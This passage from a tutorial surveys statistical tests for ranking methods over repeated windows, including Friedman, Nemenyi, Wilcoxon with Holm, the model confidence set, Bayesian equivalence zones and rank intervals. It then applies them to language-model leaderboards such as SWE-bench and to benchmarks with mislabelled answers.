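Suppose five methods have average ranks of 1.75, 2.25, 2.75, 3.75 and 4.50 over eight windows. Their squares add up to 50, so χ² = 3.2 × (50 − 45) = 16. With k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.003, so the methods are probably not all equal.

The Friedman test doesn't show which methods differ. For that, many researchers use the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

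CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The constant q accounts for the number of pairs being compared. At the 5% level, it is 2.73 for five methods and 3.16 for ten. In the example, the critical difference is 2.73 × √(30/48) = 2.16 ranks. The last method is therefore significantly worse than the top two, but none of the other eight pairs differ significantly. With ten methods and eight windows, the critical difference would be 4.8 ranks on a scale from 1 to 10.

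Like the paired t-test, both tests assume that the windows are independent.

### Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two methods directly by ranking their paired differences by absolute size and adding up the ranks of each method's wins. In the eight half-year windows of the earlier example, B's two wins were by 0.01 and 0.02. These wins have ranks 1.5 and 3.5 (tied sizes share their average rank), which add up to 5 out of a total of 36. If the signs were random, 22 of the 256 possible sign patterns would give either method a total of 5 or less, so p = 0.09.

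With many pairs of methods, some p-values will be small by chance. Holm's correction limits the probability of at least one false alarm to 5%. It sorts the m p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Suppose six pairs have p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The first three pass their thresholds of 0.0083, 0.0100 and 0.0125. The fourth fails because 0.020 is above 0.0167, so the last three pairs aren't significant.

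With few windows, the Wilcoxon test with Holm's correction is not more powerful than the Nemenyi test, although Rajabinasab and colleagues describe it that way. The smallest p-value the Wilcoxon test can produce from eight windows is 2/256, or 0.008, when one method wins all eight. For ten methods, Holm's first threshold is 0.05/45, or 0.0011, so separating any two of them takes at least 11 windows, however large the gap.

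Researchers can reduce the problem by testing fewer pairs. Comparing a new method only with nine existing ones takes nine tests, instead of the 45 needed to compare all ten with each other, provided that researchers make this choice before seeing the results.

### When the verdict depends on the other methods

A method's average rank depends on every method in the comparison. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example with 20 datasets. A beats B by 30 points on ten of them and loses by 30 points on the other ten, so the two are tied. Three more methods are then added, which score between A and B on the datasets where B wins and either above both or below both on the other ten. The average ranks of A and B are now 1.5 apart, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the difference is significant under the mean-ranks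 test.

Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In another of their examples, B is better than A on about 86% of datasets, and a sign test detects this 94% of the time with 20 datasets. Once three much stronger methods are added, the mean-rank test detects it less than 5% of the time. The strong methods don't change the gap between A's and B's ranks, but the critical difference grows with the number of methods, so B would have to win on all 20 datasets.

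The same thing happens with real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They tested naive Bayes and a more elaborate version of it together with every possible choice of two other classifiers. The difference between these two was significant in seven of the ten pools. Researchers could exploit this by adding weak variants of their own method, which push a competitor further down the ranking whenever the competitor loses.

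Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon test with a correction because its p-value depends only on the two methods being compared. For the pair above, it is 0.0002 in every pool. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, reply that significance after correction still depends on the pool, because Holm's thresholds depend on all the p-values. They took four time-series classifiers and added four others in all 3,876 possible combinations. Among the original four, they found four different patterns of significant differences, which appeared in 123, 1,876, 680 and 1,197 of the pools.

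One proposal is to drop the correction for multiple comparisons and report a table that orders the methods by average score. For each pair of methods, the table shows the average difference, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected p-value. Its proponents also point out that an honest correction would have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which nobody records.

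The table presents results well, and its existing entries don't change when a method joins or leaves. But with uncorrected p-values, ten equal methods again have a 63% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference. Holm's correction also depends less on the pool of methods than the Nemenyi test does, because only the significance threshold changes. A p-value of 0.0002 stays significant with up to about 20 methods, whatever their scores.

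Another objection to ranks, from Rajabinasab and colleagues, is that a win by 0.0001 counts as much as a win by 0.45. They multiply each rank by a weight, which is the gap between the best and worst scores on that dataset divided by the method's own lead over the worst. This makes a method's result depend again on which other methods are in the pool. If three methods score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.30, the middle one has a weight of 3.25, but if the worst method had scored 0.10, the middle one's weight would be 2.1.

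### The model confidence set

Economists often use the model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011. Instead of a verdict on every pair, it produces a list of the methods that might be the best. It works by elimination:

1. Start with all the methods, and calculate how far each one's average loss is above the average of the group, divided by its standard error.
2. Take the largest of these values, and use a block bootstrap over time to find how large it would be if all the methods were equally good.
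3. If the value is too large to be chance, remove that method and start again with the rest.
4. Stop when the test no longer finds a difference. The remaining methods are the set.

At the 10% level, the set contains the best method with a probability of at least 90% if there are enough data. The set is larger when the data are noisier, so its size shows how well the data separate the methods. The procedure uses the actual scores, so large wins count for more than small ones. Like other uses of the block bootstrap, it needs many more than eight periods.

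### Bayesian comparison with a zone of practical equivalence

A significance test can't show that two methods are equally good. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, argue that researchers should instead choose a zone of practical equivalence, such as accuracies within 0.01 of each other, and calculate the probability that the true difference lies above, inside or below it.

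In the earlier example with 20 random splits, A led by 0.02 with a corrected standard error of 0.0164. Their method assumes the true difference follows a t-distribution with that centre and spread. This gives a probability of about 73% that A is better by more than 0.01, 23% that the methods are practically equivalent (within 0.01 of each other), and 4% that B is better by more than 0.01. They make a decision only if one of these probabilities exceeds 95%, so here they would not decide. The 95% limit follows from treating a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as no decision.

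They compared five classifiers on 54 datasets, which gives 540 comparisons:

| Corrected t-test | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant (199) | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant (341) | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian method reached a decision in 222 cases and the t-test in 199. However, 40 of the 74 equivalences came from comparing a decision tree with a slightly modified version of the same tree.

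The answer depends on the chosen zone. Widening it to 0.02 in the example lowers the probability that A is practically better from 73% to 50%. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) acknowledges that the analyst sets the limits and that no choice is uniquely correct. But a 5% significance level is no less arbitrary, and a zone at least has a practical meaning.

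The probabilities are also computed from the same numbers as the corrected t-test, as the 2016 tutorial acknowledges, and rely on the same unverifiable assumption about the correlation between splits. Comparing an ordinary confidence interval with the zone gives much the same information.

For long lists, a more serious problem is that the test compares each pair separately, with a flat prior on the difference, so it does not correct for the winner's curse. A prior that treats all the methods' true scores as draws from one distribution would help by pulling extreme scores towards the average. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues noted in 2023 that Bayesian tests were not widely used.

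### Rank intervals and tiers

A rank interval gives the range of places that a method could truly occupy. To calculate it, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compare the method with each of the others using paired tests with Holm's correction, then count how many are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. If two of ten methods are significantly better than the one being ranked and five are significantly worse, its rank interval is 3 to 5.

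How clearly many methods can be ranked depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects, each asked with 100 different prompts. When they counted every answer as a separate observation, nearly every model had a definite rank. When they counted each subject as one observation, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis applies only to the questions tested, while the second also allows for new subjects. In a comparison over time, the equivalent of the second analysis is to count each window, rather than each test case, as one observation.

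A bootstrap can also produce rank intervals. We rank the methods in every resample and record how often each one takes each place. But these intervals miss the true ranks too often when methods are tied. If A leads an equally good B by chance, the resamples are drawn from data in which A is better, so A stays ahead too often. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) reports simulations in which the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. The counting method's intervals contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases.

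The same paper predicts a method's rank on a new task from its rank intervals on earlier datasets. With 51 datasets and a 50% setting, the predicted range runs from the 13th smallest lower end to the 39th smallest upper end. Each dataset's interval has a 5% risk of error, so the guaranteed coverage is 45%. The guarantee requires the new task to come from the same source as the old ones, a condition that drift would violate. It also requires the method to be chosen in advance, not because it came first.

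Tiers group methods whose order is unresolved. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, start with the top model and go down the list, adding each model to the current tier as long as all the rank intervals in that tier share at least one rank. A model that doesn't fit starts a new tier. Models in the same tier are not necessarily equally good, since there may be too little data to separate them.

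### What studies of language-model leaderboards found

Xu and colleagues applied this procedure to 14 language-model benchmarks. To estimate the winner's curse, they drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the average excess down to match the full number of tasks. To reduce the problem with ties, they drew fewer tasks than the benchmark has (for example, 268 instead of 500), so that chance gaps in the original scores would matter less.

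These are six of the 14 benchmarks, with scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 43.4 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
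| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

More than one model was in the leading tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. On seven benchmarks, the top score was more than 1 point too high. The largest corrections were for the benchmarks with only 50 tasks.

In February 2026 results on SWE-bench Verified, two models tied for first place. Each came first in about 30% of the samples, and the third-place model came first in 26%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

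Xu and colleagues checked the correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The winner's score dropped by an average of 2.38 points between the halves, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 but did not eliminate it. The size of the leading tier is less certain because it depends on the width of the intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, the tier has 13 models with 80% intervals and 24 with 95% intervals. Samples of 268 out of 500 tasks are also large enough that chance gaps probably influence the order, which would make the intervals too narrow.

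The entries on a leaderboard may also be closely related. Three of the top seven on SWE-bench Verified use the same language model, Claude 4.5 Opus, with different software around it. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on another leaderboard and notes that many were modified copies of a few base models. Treating related entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

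*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tests whether neighbours on a leaderboard can be told apart. Ten models answered the prompts of two benchmarks, and another language model judged their answers against those of a fixed reference model. Ayyagari ran the judge ten times on the same answers. A paired bootstrap then resampled the prompts 20,000 times, drawing one judge run for each prompt. Two neighbours counted as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of resamples.

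With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard, and four of the nine were on AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and AlpacaEval 2 has 805. With three other judges, the number of indistinguishable pairs ranged from two to seven. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of prompts. A perfectly consistent judge would have left the number unchanged in six of seven combinations of judge and benchmark, and reduced it by one in the seventh.

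The rule is lenient, because it would treat two equally good models as distinguishable about 10% of the time. Ayyagari notes that the count also depends on how widely spaced the models' abilities are.

Changing the judge can change the order more than repeating a run does. With Gemini as the judge, the top-three and top-five groups were the same in all ten runs. But Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put about 13 of the 45 pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard.

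Small test sets can still be useful for ranking. Tateno (2026), in *HAKARI-Bench*, built small versions of existing benchmarks for search systems and compared their rankings of models with those from three larger benchmarks. The rank correlations were between 0.973 and 0.983. This is good evidence that the small versions largely preserve the overall order, but correlations this high still allow several changes in rank among the top models.

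### Wrong labels

All these methods treat the reference answers as correct. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (*SALUS*, 2026) checked 200 random questions by hand from BIRD, a benchmark for systems that translate questions into database queries, and found that 34% had a wrong reference answer. Using an automatic checker, they estimate that 37% of the 1,534 questions in the public development set have wrong reference answers, with a 95% interval of 30% to 43%.

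Correcting one answer changes the gap between two systems by at most two questions, when one system gains a question and the other loses one. Zhou and colleagues assume that all 564 wrong answers have this maximum effect, in random directions. The gap would then have a standard deviation of 2√564/1,534, or 3.1 percentage points, and only a gap above 5.1 points would be safe. The next 20 systems are all within 5.1 points of the leader.

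This is a worst case, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Two strong systems often give the same answer, and correcting the reference then changes both scores equally. If only a fifth of the corrections changed the gap, by one question each, the threshold would be 1.1 points. The top systems are typically 1 to 3 points apart, so many of the gaps would exceed it. However, the paper cites an earlier audit in which actual corrections moved systems by up to nine places in the ranking.

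Wrong labels can make a ranking look more stable if the same kind of mistake appears in every window and so keeps favouring the same system. In BIRD, the rankings of the top 30 systems on the development set and a hidden test set had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, higher than the 0.41 that the worst-case calculation predicts. Zhou and colleagues suspect that both sets contain similar errors, but the calculation may also have overestimated the noise.

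### Choosing one method from a tie

A user choosing one method should first compare the confidence interval for the gap with the smallest gap that would matter, as in the hospital example. If the whole interval lies inside the zone of practical equivalence, the user should choose based on cost, speed, ease of retraining or familiarity.

If the interval is too wide to settle the question, it helps most to collect more data from the user's own application and test only the tied methods on them. Three finalists form only three pairs, compared with 45 for ten methods, so the correction for multiple tests is much milder. Fresh cases also remove the winner's curse from the earlier selection, although choosing the best of the three introduces a small new one.

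If there is no time or money for another test, the method with the highest score is still a reasonable choice, other things being equal, though it will probably do somewhat worse than its published score. Someone who already uses a method from the leading tier has little reason to switch. If ten methods are equally good, a user who moves to the latest leader after every window will change methods nine times out of ten and gain nothing.
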